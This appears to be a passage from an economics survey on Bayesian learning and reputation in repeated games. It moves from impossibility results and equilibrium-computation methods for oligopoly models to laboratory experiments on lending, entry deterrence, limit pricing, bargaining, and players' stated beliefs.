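Every strategy of player 1 has what Nachbar calls an "evil twin", a strategy of player 2 against which player 1 would eventually see that its own strategy was a mistake. Diversity means that the evil twin is among the strategies player 1 can learn to predict, and learnability means that player 1 would then discover the mistake, so its strategy cannot have been a best reply. The result holds even if players randomise and only approximately optimise. Players can therefore learn to predict each other and play best replies only if their priors already exclude some strategies, which is a weak version of the agreement that learning was supposed to explain.

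Foster and Young make a stronger claim in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), with no restrictions on the priors. Their players also play matching pennies, but for prizes such as ice cream and milkshakes, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. These tastes are the players' types, drawn once from a continuous distribution.

Suppose first that both players care only about the current round. If A is confident enough that B will play tails, A has one best move and will play it. If B predicts that move, B will play heads, so A's forecast is wrong. Both can therefore forecast well only if at least one of them intends to randomise. But a rational player randomises only when it expects exactly the same payoff from both moves. If B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, for example, B will randomise only if its payoffs satisfy one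 exact equation. Any round has finitely many possible histories and therefore finitely many possible forecasts, so the probability that randomly drawn payoffs satisfy any of these equations is zero.

Foster and Young extend the result to players with any discount factors below 1. They consider two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires randomising over all moves, and they make small random changes to the payoffs. With probability one, at least one player fails to learn to predict the other's moves, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

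This is compatible with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players know each other's strategies. A forecast based on the public belief can be right on average over all the types a rival might be, even though the actual rival is certain to play one move. An outsider who saw only the frequencies of moves might think both players were randomising correctly.

### How much the objections rule out

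Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play. Suppose two firms choose between two markets and profit only if they choose different ones. If firm 1 always picks the first market, its evil twin does too, and neither profits. An optimising rival would choose the second market once it could predict firm 1, so firm 1 can safely leave the twin out of its prior. Norman shows that rational learning is possible in many coordination games like this. In matching pennies, the evil twin's play is profitable, so the objection stands.

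Another response is to build a set of strategies large enough to contain its own best replies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that programs can consult about the behaviour of programs that can also consult it. The resulting set includes every computable strategy and a best reply to every reasonable prior over the set. Bayesian players who draw their beliefs from this set converge to approximate Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game.

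An earlier version, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), describes the solution as "purely theoretical". A program can approximate the strategies to any accuracy, but it cannot compute the size of the remaining error. The oracle also picks one consistent set of mutual predictions, and every player knows which one, so some of the agreement that Nachbar identified remains.

The construction is consistent with Foster and Young's result. When the payoffs of matching pennies are known, both players can be exactly indifferent between their moves. For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues use players who repeatedly draw one hypothesis at random from their posterior and act as if it were true. These players randomise without being indifferent, so they are not perfectly rational in Foster and Young's sense. *Belief Learning* makes the related point that the failure applies to players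 who optimise exactly. A player who accepts a tiny loss can randomise when its moves are almost equally good, and its rival can then predict the probability of each move.

In oligopoly, the objections matter most where firms have to be unpredictable, such as when timing promotions. In the quantity duopoly, a firm's best output changes smoothly with its forecast, so a small forecasting mistake leads to a small error in output, and no one has to randomise. However, Foster and Young also show that if payoffs are subject to normally distributed shocks, prediction can fail with positive probability in any finite game.

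### Learning without foresight

Two papers from 2026 avoid these problems by assuming that players ignore their influence on what others learn. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, drop the assumption that players know the distribution of types. Nature draws new types from the same distribution every round. After each round, everyone sees all the types and updates their beliefs about the distribution. Players may start with different priors, but they know each other's.

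In the one-round duopoly, for instance, firm 2 might draw a new cost each round, low with an unknown probability. If firm 1 starts with a uniform prior and sees a low cost in 7 of the first 10 rounds, it puts the probability of a low cost next time at 8/12 and produces 2.56. If it knew that the true probability was 0.7, it would produce 2.53. After 70 low costs in 100 rounds, its output is within 0.003 of what it would produce if it knew.

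Tao and Xu prove that equilibrium play converges to the Bayesian Nash equilibrium for the true distribution of types, and they show how fast. Their players may be averse to risk about both a rival's current type and the distribution itself. Risk about the distribution fades as data accumulate, but risk about the rival's current type remains because each round's type is a new draw. The players therefore end up in a one-shot game with a fixed prior that they have learned from experience.

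Assuming that players are short-sighted makes little difference here. Everyone sees the types regardless of what anyone does, so no move can change what others believe about the distribution. A far-sighted player whose strategy depended only on beliefs would act like a short-sighted one. In the duopoly with a permanent cost, however, the assumption removes the reason to signal.

*Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies firms that do not know they have rivals. Prices are sticky, so next round's price depends partly on this round's price and partly on the price implied by demand and total output. Each firm sees only the price and its own output. It fits a statistical model in which it is the only firm, chooses the best output for that model, and occasionally varies its output at random to learn more.

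The fitted model is wrong, but it takes in the rivals' behaviour. Suppose the next price is half the current price plus half of (10 minus total output), apart from noise, and the rival produces 1 plus a fifth of the current price. The next price is then

0.4 × current price + 4.5 − 0.5 × own output

A firm that does not know about its rival will estimate roughly these numbers and conclude that the market is smaller and less sticky than it is. The best output under this wrong model is also the best reply to the rival's strategy. As both firms keep re-estimating, each replies to the other's recent behavior.

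Chu and colleagues prove that, under a stability condition, the firms converge to the Nash equilibrium they would reach with full information. The error shrinks at best like t^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as long. When the equilibrium is not stable enough, outputs keep oscillating in their simulations. They also mention earlier studies in which independent learning algorithms reached seemingly collusive prices, so such algorithms do not always converge to the competitive outcome.

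In their simulated duopolies, firms earn less and the market is more concentrated during learning than in equilibrium. Total surplus is persistently lower only when prices are very sticky. Publishing total output speeds up learning and reduces these losses. In Spector's model, by contrast, far-sighted firms used published market shares to signal their costs.

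## Computing an equilibrium when beliefs make the state too large

Suppose that four firms compete and each has one of three possible costs, independent of the others' and known only to itself. Describing the public belief about one firm takes two numbers, because the probabilities of its three possible costs must sum to 1, so describing the belief about all four takes eight. A grid with 20 values for each number has 20⁸ points, or about 26 billion, even without demand, capacity or anything else that changes over time.

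Some of these points are impossible, such as probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 for two costs of the same firm. Leaving them out cuts the grid to 210 points per firm, or about 1.9 billion in total. If the firms are identical apart from their private costs, the order of the four beliefs doesn't matter, and about 83 million points remain. Vasal and colleagues' backward method over beliefs has to solve a fixed-point problem at each point. At a millisecond per problem, a single round would take almost a day with four firms, six weeks with five and four years with six.

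### When types become public after every round

If everyone learns every firm's cost at the end of each round, the belief about the next round depends only on those costs and on how costs change. With four firms and three possible costs each, there are then 81 public states.

In the separating price model, prices reveal costs. The program must still calculate what a firm would gain by misleading its rival, so a duopoly firm's value function depends on three numbers: its true cost last period, the cost its rival believes it had, and the rival's cost last period. With eight grid points for each, the function has 512 values. To solve a game with no last round, Sweeting and colleagues guess the pricing rules, calculate what the firms would earn if they used those rules forever, and find new rules given those earnings. They repeat this until prices change by less than a hundredth of a cent.

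Even with this small state, computation becomes slow as the number of firms grows. With three different firms and eight-point grids, 50 repetitions would require solving 25,600 differential equations. Sweeting and colleagues noticed that a firm's pricing rule shifts up or down with beliefs but barely changes shape, so they solve for the rule at some beliefs and interpolate the rest. One solution then takes between 3 and 20 minutes. The method finds only separating equilibria.

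Disclosure rules can make types public without relying on separation. In Ko (2024), *Stationary Bayesian–Markov Equilibria in Bayesian Stochastic Games with Periodic Revelation*, types are private when players act but become public, along with the actions, when the payoffs arrive. One of Ko's examples is a quantity duopoly whose firms publish financial statements, as American companies do in their annual Form 10-K. Beliefs at the start of each round depend only on the previous round's costs and outputs, and a firm's strategy depends on those and on its own current cost.

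Ko proves that a game of this kind always has an equilibrium whose strategies do not change with the date, but belief-based equilibria have no such general guarantee. Ko's theorem requires types to come from a continuous range in which no single type has positive probability. Each player then averages over a continuum of rival types, which fills the gaps in the set of possible expected payoffs.

Ko computes the equilibrium by starting from a guess of each player's value function and repeatedly substituting it into the equation that defines that function. Ko states that this process always converges. That is true for a single decision-maker, but in a game each step must also find an equilibrium among the players, and there may be several. A modeller should therefore check convergence in each application.

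The main drawback of this shortcut is that it removes signalling. A high-cost firm gains nothing by copying a low-cost firm's output, because its rival will learn its true cost before they next compete. Longer delays make the model more realistic but also larger. If types and actions become public only after several rounds, a firm's whole undisclosed history replaces its type. With three costs, three possible outputs and a lag of four rounds, each firm can have 3⁷ = 2,187 private histories, not counting what it has learned from its profits.

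### Storing payoffs instead of beliefs

Fershtman and Pakes (2011), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information: A Framework for Empirical Work*, let types stay hidden but do not ask firms to calculate beliefs about them. Each firm knows the public record and its own private information, which together form its information set. For each information set, it stores the discounted profit that it expects from every available action. An experience-based equilibrium meets three conditions:

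- Play stays within a certain set of states and keeps returning to each of them.
- In these states, every firm takes the action with the highest stored value.
- The stored value of that action equals the average discounted profit it really brings.

A firm's average profits still reflect Bayesian updating, although the firm never calculates the probabilities. Suppose a rival that has just run two promotions is low-cost nine times out of ten. The firm's average profit after seeing two promotions already incorporates that 9/10 probability.

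Fershtman and Pakes find such an equilibrium with a form of reinforcement learning:

1. Start in any state, with high stored values for all actions.
2. Let each firm take the action with the highest stored value.
3. Calculate the firms' profits and draw the next state at random, using the probabilities that their actions imply.
4. For each firm, add this round's profit to δ times the best stored value in the next state. Average the result into the stored value of the action that the firm took.
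5. Move to the next state and repeat.

For example, suppose a firm is taking an action for the tenth time in the same information set, and the stored value is 100. It earns 8, the best stored value in the next state is 105, and δ is 0.9. This experience is worth 8 + 94.5 = 102.5, so the stored value rises by a tenth of the difference, to 100.25. The high starting values encourage exploration because they make untried actions look attractive.

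The method avoids summing over every type a rival might have, and it spends little computing time on states that play rarely reaches. It is not guaranteed to converge, so Fershtman and Pakes periodically stop it to run a test. They hold the stored values fixed, simulate a long run of play and compare each stored value with the average result. They then subtract the part of the gap that comes from sampling error.

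Suppose a stored value is 100, and 400 simulated visits give an average of 102 with a standard deviation of 30. The squared gap is 4, and sampling error accounts for 30²/400 = 2.25 of it. The remaining 1.75 implies an error of about 1.3 per cent in the stored value. The test averages these squared errors, giving more weight to states that the simulation visits more often, and the algorithm stops when the average is small enough.

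### Maintaining power stations

Fershtman and Pakes apply the method to an electricity market with two firms, one owning three large generators and the other four small ones. On each day that a generator runs, its cost level rises by 0, 1 or 2 steps, with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. After four steps it has to shut down. Maintenance returns it to the lowest cost level but takes it off the market for a day. It costs 15,000 for a large generator and 6,000 for a small one. Each firm sees when its rival does maintenance, but not the rival's cost levels.

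In principle the entire history matters, because each firm's past maintenance depended on what it knew at the time about its rival's maintenance. Fershtman and Pakes limit this history in three ways. In one version, a regulator publishes all cost levels every six days. In another, firms remember only the last five days of maintenance, and in the third, only how long ago each generator had maintenance. Profits and consumer surplus are almost identical in all three. The version with regulator disclosures has about a million information sets per firm, and the version with the shortest memory has fewer than half as many. The algorithm would have passed its stopping test within 200 million rounds, which took at most five hours.

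The comparison with two other arrangements is more surprising. In one, the firms see each other's cost levels. In the other, a planner who sees everything chooses maintenance to maximise total surplus.

| | Private cost levels | Public cost levels | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days between maintenance, large generators | 2.94 | 1.62 | 2.81 |
| Days between maintenance, small generators | 1.97 | 1.55 | 2.60 |
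| Weekday price | 1,206 | 1,293 | 990 |
| Consumer surplus (millions) | 20.51 | 19.70 | 22.21 |
| Total profit (millions) | 4.78 | 4.95 | 4.12 |
| Total surplus (millions) | 25.29 | 24.65 | 26.34 |

When cost levels are public, the firms take generators off the market about 70 per cent more often than the planner would, which leaves consumers worse off. When cost levels are private, the frequency is closer to the planner's, but the firms sometimes shut down the wrong generator. When the firm with small generators shuts down just one, 30 per cent of the time it is not the most expensive one. Fershtman and Pakes conclude that the firms use maintenance partly as a signal. However, they report only one equilibrium for each arrangement, and others may exist, so some of the difference between arrangements may come from which equilibrium the algorithm found.

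### Actions that nobody tries

The weakness of experience-based equilibrium is that it places few restrictions on the values of actions that firms do not take. Suppose an incumbent's stored value for fighting entrants is too low, so it always gives in. It then never learns that fighting would have scared off later entrants. High starting values help because they lead the incumbent to try fighting early on, but the results may be misleading because the entrants' strategies are still changing then. Fershtman and Pakes accept that their concept therefore allows more equilibria than perfect Bayesian equilibrium does.

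They also offer a stricter version, in which the algorithm updates the value of every action in each state it visits by simulating what the action would have led to. This takes more memory and computation, and it does not determine the values of actions that lead outside the set of regularly visited states. Pakes proposes a further test for these actions in the lecture slides *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information: Experience Based Equilibria*. For each one, the program simulates play until it returns to the regularly visited states and checks whether the action would have earned the firm more than the equilibrium action. The firms' simulated responses outside those states come from stored values that may rest on very little experience, so the responses can be as arbitrary as the off-path beliefs in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

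When types are permanent, learning about them eventually ends, and the conditions for an experience-based equilibrium apply only to the states that remain afterwards. These conditions therefore barely restrict behaviour in the early rounds of Bonatti and colleagues' market, when signalling is strongest. The algorithm also picks one best action in each information set, so it cannot represent an incumbent that fights with probability 1/3.

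### Searching over public beliefs in poker

Poker programs handle a very large set of possible beliefs by examining only those relevant to the current decision. A player in two-player Texas hold'em can hold any of 1,326 pairs of private cards. ReBeL, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2020, uses the probabilities of both players' possible hands as its state. It solves a small game covering the next few moves, and a neural network estimates the value of the beliefs reached at the end of those moves.

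This solves a different problem from repeated competition between the same firms. The dealer reshuffles before each hand, so the private cards are not lasting types, and what a player reveals about one hand gives no information about the cards in the next. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, so each player's expected payoff at a given belief is the same in every equilibrium. In an oligopoly, payoffs at the same belief can differ across equilibria, and in that case a network would have no single value to learn.

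### What newer algorithms find and miss

Many learning programs use first-order methods, which repeatedly adjust each player's strategy in the direction that raises its payoff. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, tested four of them on small games in which a sender with a private type chooses a signal and a receiver responds. All four reliably found the equilibrium when it was unique and strict, meaning that each type has one best signal and the receiver has one best response to each signal. When the only equilibrium was one in which players randomized and the types' signals partly overlapped, three methods failed and the fourth succeeded only sometimes. When there were several pooling equilibria, the results of three methods depended on the starting point.

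Sahitaj and colleagues also prove that, if the sender uses every signal, an equilibrium meets a standard condition for local stability exactly when it is strict. Some first-order methods are certain to reach such a strict equilibrium if they start close enough to it, and how close depends on the probability of the rarest type. In an example with two equally likely types, the theorem covers starting strategies whose probabilities differ from the equilibrium's by less than 1/8 in total. If one type had a probability of 1 per cent, the limit would be 1/400. The methods may succeed from further away, but reputation models are a hard case for them because these models combine rare types with mixed play.

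Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, study a game in which each player has its own noisy data and the regress of beliefs about beliefs does not end. Two players influence the same moving system, which one wants to keep close to a target and the other wants to push away. If player 2 does nothing, player 1 needs only an estimate of the system. Player 2's best reply requires estimates of the system and of player 1's estimate, player 1's next reply requires estimates of all of those, and so on. When four numbers describe the system, player 2 tracks 64 numbers after replying eight times.

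The extra estimates soon stop mattering. In the base case, the value of the game settled after 11 rounds of replies, and even after one round it was within 3 per cent of its final level. Guan and colleagues say this is because players can barely influence or detect the higher-order beliefs. They found the same pattern in 1,000 randomly generated systems but have no general proof that the process converges. Higher-order beliefs may matter more in an oligopoly, because firms can gain together by raising prices, while these players' interests are directly opposed.

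### Checking a computed equilibrium

A program that stops has found numbers that satisfy its own stopping rule. Four checks help to establish whether those numbers describe an equilibrium, and whether it is the only one:

1. **Start from several points.** Sweeting and colleagues found several equilibria in some versions of their model with two cost types and no last round, even though they had narrowed down how rivals interpret prices. Runs of a learning algorithm should include low as well as high starting values, and a study should report every equilibrium that turns up.

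2. **Change the belief grid.** Evenly spaced points can miss what happens at small probabilities. Take the chain-store game with an entry gain of 1/2, a deterrence payoff of 2, twenty entrants left and a prior of 1/1000. An ordinary incumbent's true value is 22. On a grid of 20 evenly spaced beliefs, the two nearest points are 0 and 1/19, where the true values are 0 and 32. A straight line between them gives 0.6. Spacing the points evenly in the logarithm of the odds works better, because each piece of evidence then moves the belief by a fixed distance.

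3. **Test deviations off the path.** The program should calculate the payoff from moves that no type makes in equilibrium, and repeat the calculation with different off-path beliefs. A solution that depends on particular off-path beliefs, as deterrence does in the chain-store game, needs an argument for those beliefs.

4. **Compare with complete information.** In the duopoly, setting μ to 1 should give outputs of 7/3 and 10/3. In Sweeting and colleagues' two-type model, a cost that is equally likely to stay or change makes signals worthless, so the program should return the one-shot prices. A jump near the limit is not always a bug, however, since a long chain-store game really does have one at a prior of zero.

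## Testing the model in the laboratory

An economist studying a real market cannot directly observe firms' types, priors or payoffs. If a firm's rivals react less to a price cut than the model predicts, they may be bad at updating their beliefs, or they may have started from a different prior. A laboratory experiment removes much of this ambiguity. The experimenter creates the types by paying some players differently from others, tells players how likely each type is, and has the same people play the game dozens of times. The experimenter can also ask players what they expect an opponent to do and pay them for accuracy.

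### Lending to a borrower who may be honest

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) uses a lending game with the same structure as the chain-store game. One borrower faces eight bankers in turn. Each banker sees everything that has happened so far and decides whether to lend, and a borrower who gets a loan either repays or defaults. An ordinary borrower earns more from a loan by defaulting than by repaying. With a small probability, which the experimenters announced, the borrower is instead an honest type, whose payoffs make repaying the better choice.

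Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the sessions in which 33 per cent of borrowers were honest:

| | Banker | Ordinary borrower |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Default | −100 | 150 |

A banker breaks even if the probability of repayment is 11/14, or 0.79. By the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store game, a banker with n rounds left, including the current one, lends if the belief μ that the borrower is honest is above (11/14)ⁿ. An ordinary borrower gains 90 by defaulting now. The next loan is worth 140 more to this borrower than no loan, so the next banker must lend with probability 90/140, or 0.64, to keep the borrower indifferent. If the borrower has received and repaid every loan so far, the equilibrium is:

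| Round | Belief μ | Banker lends with probability | Ordinary borrower repays with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0 |

After Camerer and Weigelt's subjects had played the eight-round game many times, ordinary borrowers generally repaid early on, and in every design they defaulted more and more often as the end approached. But they began to default later than predicted and did so less often. Bankers also sometimes lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, which the equilibrium rules out because a default proves that the borrower is ordinary.

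### The homemade prior

Camerer and Weigelt suggested that subjects bring their own beliefs into the laboratory. A banker may think that some people will repay even if the experimenter pays them to default. The homemade prior is the probability that bankers attach to this. If it is 0.17, the starting belief in the sessions above rises from 0.33 to 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67 = 0.44. An ordinary borrower then repays for certain through round 4 and with probability 0.85 in round 5, so defaults begin one round later.

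Camerer and Weigelt estimated the homemade prior from the round in which substantial defaulting began, and got about 0.17 both when 33 per cent of borrowers were honest and when 10 per cent were. They then ran sessions with no honest borrowers. With a prior of zero, no banker should lend, but bankers lent and borrowers repaid, and a homemade prior of about 0.17 again fitted best.

This agreement across three designs was impressive, but each estimate used only a small part of the data. Schmidt re-estimated the homemade prior from every decision in the last two thirds of each session, when subjects knew the game better. To allow for moves that never occur in equilibrium, Schmidt assumed that a random move sometimes replaces the one a player intended. The analysis also covers later sessions from Ochs and Neral (1992), *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*.

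| Sessions | Homemade prior, single sessions | Homemade prior, sessions pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Weigelt, no honest borrowers | 0.19, 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 10 per cent honest | 0.09, 0.10, 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 33 per cent honest | 0.07, 0.07, 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Ochs and Neral, same payoffs as the 33 per cent sessions | 0.05, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Ochs and Neral, smaller payoff from default | 0.27, 0.28, 0.31, 0.33 | 0.30 |

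These estimates come from 444 eight-round games from Camerer and Weigelt and 420 six-round games from Ochs and Neral. Some homemade prior is clearly necessary, because in the sessions with no honest borrowers, the equilibrium without one fitted so badly that Schmidt's best estimate treated every decision as a coin toss. But the size of the homemade prior varies widely, even between sessions with the same design.

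The bankers' homemade prior may be correct, since some subjects may really prefer to repay. Schmidt tested a version in which the share of ordinary borrowers who act honestly equals the share bankers expect, and it fitted individual sessions about as well.

### When the payoffs change

Ochs and Neral first replicated Camerer and Weigelt's results with similar parameters, then tested the theory by reducing what an ordinary borrower gets from defaulting. In equilibrium, this should not affect how often borrowers default, because their randomising has to keep the bankers indifferent and the bankers' payoffs are unchanged. But bankers should lend less often. If default paid 100 instead of 150, for example, the probability of a loan after a string of repayments would fall from 0.64 to 0.44.

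The model predicts that when the temptation to default is smaller, borrowers default just as often and bankers lend less. This is strange at first sight, because a smaller temptation to default makes lending look safer. In the experiment, borrowers changed how often they defaulted, and bankers did not lend less.

Ochs and Neral concluded that no homemade prior of Camerer and Weigelt's kind, a belief about how many people are honest by nature, could account for how play responded to a change in the borrower's payoff. In Schmidt's estimates, this prior rises from 0.06 to 0.30 when only that payoff changes. If 33 per cent of borrowers are honest, a rise of this size moves the start of defaulting from round 2 to round 4 of the six-round game. Such a belief has no reason to depend on the borrower's payoff, so the change in the estimate must reflect some other failure of the model.

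Ochs and Neral's design also differed from Camerer and Weigelt's in that one banker faced the borrower for all six rounds and the experimenters automatically repaid honest borrowers' loans. These differences may explain why the two studies' results are not fully comparable, but they do not affect the comparison between Ochs and Neral's own two designs.

The homemade prior helps the theory only if the same value works in more than one setting. An economist who estimates a new value for every session can explain almost any date at which defaults begin, but cannot predict the next session. If the value has to stay the same across settings, the theory can be tested, and Ochs and Neral's data refute it.

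Schmidt also tried another fix, in which everyone knows that moves sometimes go wrong by accident, as when a cheque gets lost in the post. A default then damages a reputation without destroying it. With Schmidt's estimates for the 33 per cent sessions, a default in round 1 lowers the belief from 0.44 to 0.26 instead of to 0, and the next banker tries to lend about 29 per cent of the time. This version explains why bankers sometimes forgave a default, but it fitted less well overall than the homemade prior alone. Against a more flexible model, Schmidt rejected the version with mutually understood errors in 11 of 15 sessions and the homemade prior alone in 4.

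### Fighting entrants

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game. One incumbent faced eight entrants in turn, and in some sessions the experimenters planted tough incumbents. Ordinary incumbents fought early entrants at a high rate, even in sessions without planted incumbents, where Selten's argument implies that no incumbent would fight.

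A homemade prior could explain why subjects fought, but Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions and found important departures from more general sequential equilibrium models. Schmidt notes that homemade priors would not explain these departures.

The experiment is more informative about reputation than about pricing. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) raise the objection that its two moves, fighting and giving in, are too simple for economists to learn much from them about real markets. Experiments that let incumbents choose prices have found predatory pricing less reliably. Bruttel and Glöckner report that incumbents in a classroom experiment with several markets only sometimes reached a monopoly position.

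*Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* compares chain-store and buyer-seller games in which a player building a reputation faces either one opponent for the whole game or a series of opponents who each play once. Equilibrium theory predicts that the reputation builder will behave the same way in both cases. In the laboratory, opponents who stayed for the whole game challenged the reputation builder significantly more often. Reputation builders were more predictable than the equilibrium's mixed strategies require, so a challenge revealed more about what they would do next. An opponent who stays can use that information later, but when each opponent plays only once, it benefits only those who come afterward.

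### Limit pricing with seven outputs

Experiments on limit pricing show how players arrive at pooling or separation. *Learning and Transfer in Signaling Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2004) describes a version in which a monopolist has a high or low cost with equal probability and chooses an output from 1 to 7. An entrant sees the output but not the cost, and decides whether to enter. If the entrant's decision did not depend on output, a high-cost monopolist would choose 2 and a low-cost one would choose 4. Outputs 6 and 7 cost a high-cost monopolist so much that it earns more from 2, even if choosing 2 brings in the entrant.

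Whether the types can pool depends on the entrant's payoffs. In one version, an entrant who has learned nothing about the monopolist's cost expects 187 from entering and 250 from staying out, so a high-cost monopolist can deter entry by copying a low-cost one. In the other version, such an entrant expects 350 from entering, so pooling fails, and in a pure-strategy equilibrium a low-cost monopolist has to choose at least 6 to prove its cost is low. The intuitive criterion leaves pooling at 4 or 5 and separation at 6 in the first version, and only separation at 6 in the second.

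In Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997), *Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, subjects reached an equilibrium gradually rather than by working it out at the start. Monopolists first chose the outputs that would be best if entrants ignored them. High-cost monopolists then began copying low-cost ones. Low-cost monopolists separated themselves only where pooling could not last. When both pooling and separating equilibria existed, which one subjects reached depended on their earlier play.

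The same economists tested the intuitive criterion more directly in *Adaptive Learning vs. Equilibrium Refinements in an Entry Limit Pricing Game* (1997). The criterion assumes entrants know that a high-cost monopolist would never choose outputs such as 6. High-cost monopolists never did, but play reached the separating equilibrium more often and faster when entrants could more easily see that these outputs were bad for a high-cost firm. The criterion predicts no such difference.

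### Imitating obstinate bargainers

In Abreu and Gul's bargaining model, ordinary players imitate committed types who never reduce their demands. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types*, planted such obstinate types in the laboratory, and ordinary subjects did imitate them. Some subjects behaved like a type the experimenters had not planted, opening by asking only for what the obstinate demand would leave them. But subjects made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their disputes lasted longer.

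Malik, Mihm and colleagues, in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, ran a similar experiment with planted obstinate types, which never back down. When players did not know each other's gender, men imitated the obstinate types more often than women did. When they knew it, this difference disappeared. Abreu and Gul's model does not allow for such an effect, since the incentive to imitate depends only on the payoffs and the probabilities of commitment. Players' identities evidently affect either their expectations or their bargaining preferences, but we cannot tell which from choices alone.

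### Asking players what they expect

All these studies infer beliefs from actions. A borrower who repays too often may think that bankers hold a high homemade prior, or may like repaying. Asking players for their beliefs lets the experimenter test separately how well they form beliefs and how well they act on them.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games: An Experiment* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024) measured players' beliefs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 51 if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the other player 22. The experiment had 302 subjects in 16 sessions. In half the sessions, each game lasted eight rounds, and in the other half it continued after each round with probability 7/8. Subjects changed partners after every game. From the fifth game on, they stated in each round how likely the other player was to cooperate,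 and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a bonus.

These answers are forecasts of a rival's next move. Aoyagi and colleagues connect them to beliefs about the rival's type by treating each strategy as a type. Suppose a player thinks that the rival either always defects, always cooperates, or cooperates until somebody defects. If the player forecasts cooperation with probability 0.6 in round 1, the probability that the rival always defects must be 0.4. Now suppose the player defects, the rival cooperates, and the player's next forecast is 0.1. Only a rival that always cooperates would cooperate again, so that type's initial probability must have been 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The remaining 0.54 is the initial probability that the rival cooperates until somebody defects.

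Subjects' average forecasts of cooperation were within one percentage point of the actual rate in the eight-round game and within two over the first eight rounds of the other game. When subjects cooperated in round 1 and their partner defected, their forecast of cooperation fell by more than 40 percentage points on average. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, subjects put the chance that their partner would cooperate again below 60 per cent if the game was about to end and above 95 per cent if it might continue.

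The errors were small but systematic. In the eight-round game, subjects whose partners had always cooperated foresaw only about 60 per cent of the drop in cooperation between rounds 6 and 7. In the open-ended game, they underestimated cooperation in round 1 by 11 points.

Accurate forecasts do not prove that subjects used Bayes' rule. Aoyagi and colleagues assume Bayesian updating when they recover beliefs about strategies, so the recovered beliefs cannot test it. These beliefs do suggest that subjects had no common prior, even late in the sessions. In the open-ended game, subjects who always defected expected everyone else to do the same. Those who cooperated until somebody defected thought there was an 80 per cent chance that their partner used the same strategy, although only about 18 per cent of subjects did. Subjects who copied their partner's last move put that chance at only 28 per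 cent for their own strategy.

**How subjects acted on their beliefs.** Most subjects' strategies were close to the best reply to their own stated beliefs. In the eight-round game, about 38 per cent of subjects used the best of the ten strategies that Aoyagi and colleagues considered, given their beliefs, and another 39 per cent earned at least 86 per cent of the best possible payoff. Those who always defected did much worse, given what they believed. In the open-ended game, the exception was the 11 per cent who always cooperated. The best reply to their beliefs was to always defect, so they may have cared about their partner's payoff.

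The results help explain why cooperation lasts so long in a game with a known end. Suppose a subject is 95 per cent sure that the rival will cooperate in round 7, and expects any defection in that round to end cooperation. If the rival is more than 54 per cent likely to cooperate in round 8 after both cooperate in round 7, the subject should wait until round 8 to defect. Otherwise, the subject should defect in round 7. An error of a few percentage points in the subject's belief about round 8 can therefore delay defection by a round. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of subjects cooperated more than they should have, given how others actually played, because their beliefs were slightly too optimistic.

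Evidence that people act on their beliefs is weaker in other experiments. Aoyagi and colleagues cite earlier experiments with one-shot games, and subjects mostly chose best replies in only some of them. They also cite an experiment by Duffy and colleagues in which subjects played against robots that they knew would cooperate until somebody defected. These subjects failed to choose best replies even though they had nothing to learn about their rival's type.

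### Simpler rules and the predictions that survive

Subjects who follow a simple rule might look strategic. Schmidt tested a rule under which bankers and both types of borrower choose with fixed probabilities, whatever has happened so far. This model had more free parameters than the homemade-prior model but fitted much worse, so the history of repayments mattered to subjects.

A rule that predicts a rival will repeat its last move also fails. In round 7 of Aoyagi and colleagues' eight-round game, its forecasts would have been almost three times as over-optimistic as the subjects' were. Subjects also did not just report the average behaviour they had met in earlier games, since in 58 per cent of cases their round 1 forecast differed from that average by more than 20 points.

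A more serious alternative is fictitious play, in which players forecast opponents' moves from their past frequencies and choose a best reply. It had fit earlier signalling experiments well. Cooper and Kagel tested it by letting subjects settle into pooling in the limit-pricing game, then changing the entrants' payoffs so that pooling could no longer deter entry. Players who only count past moves would expect entrants to keep staying out, so low-cost monopolists should be slower to separate than beginners. The subjects who had switched games instead separated more often than beginners, and about as often as subjects with long experience of the new game.

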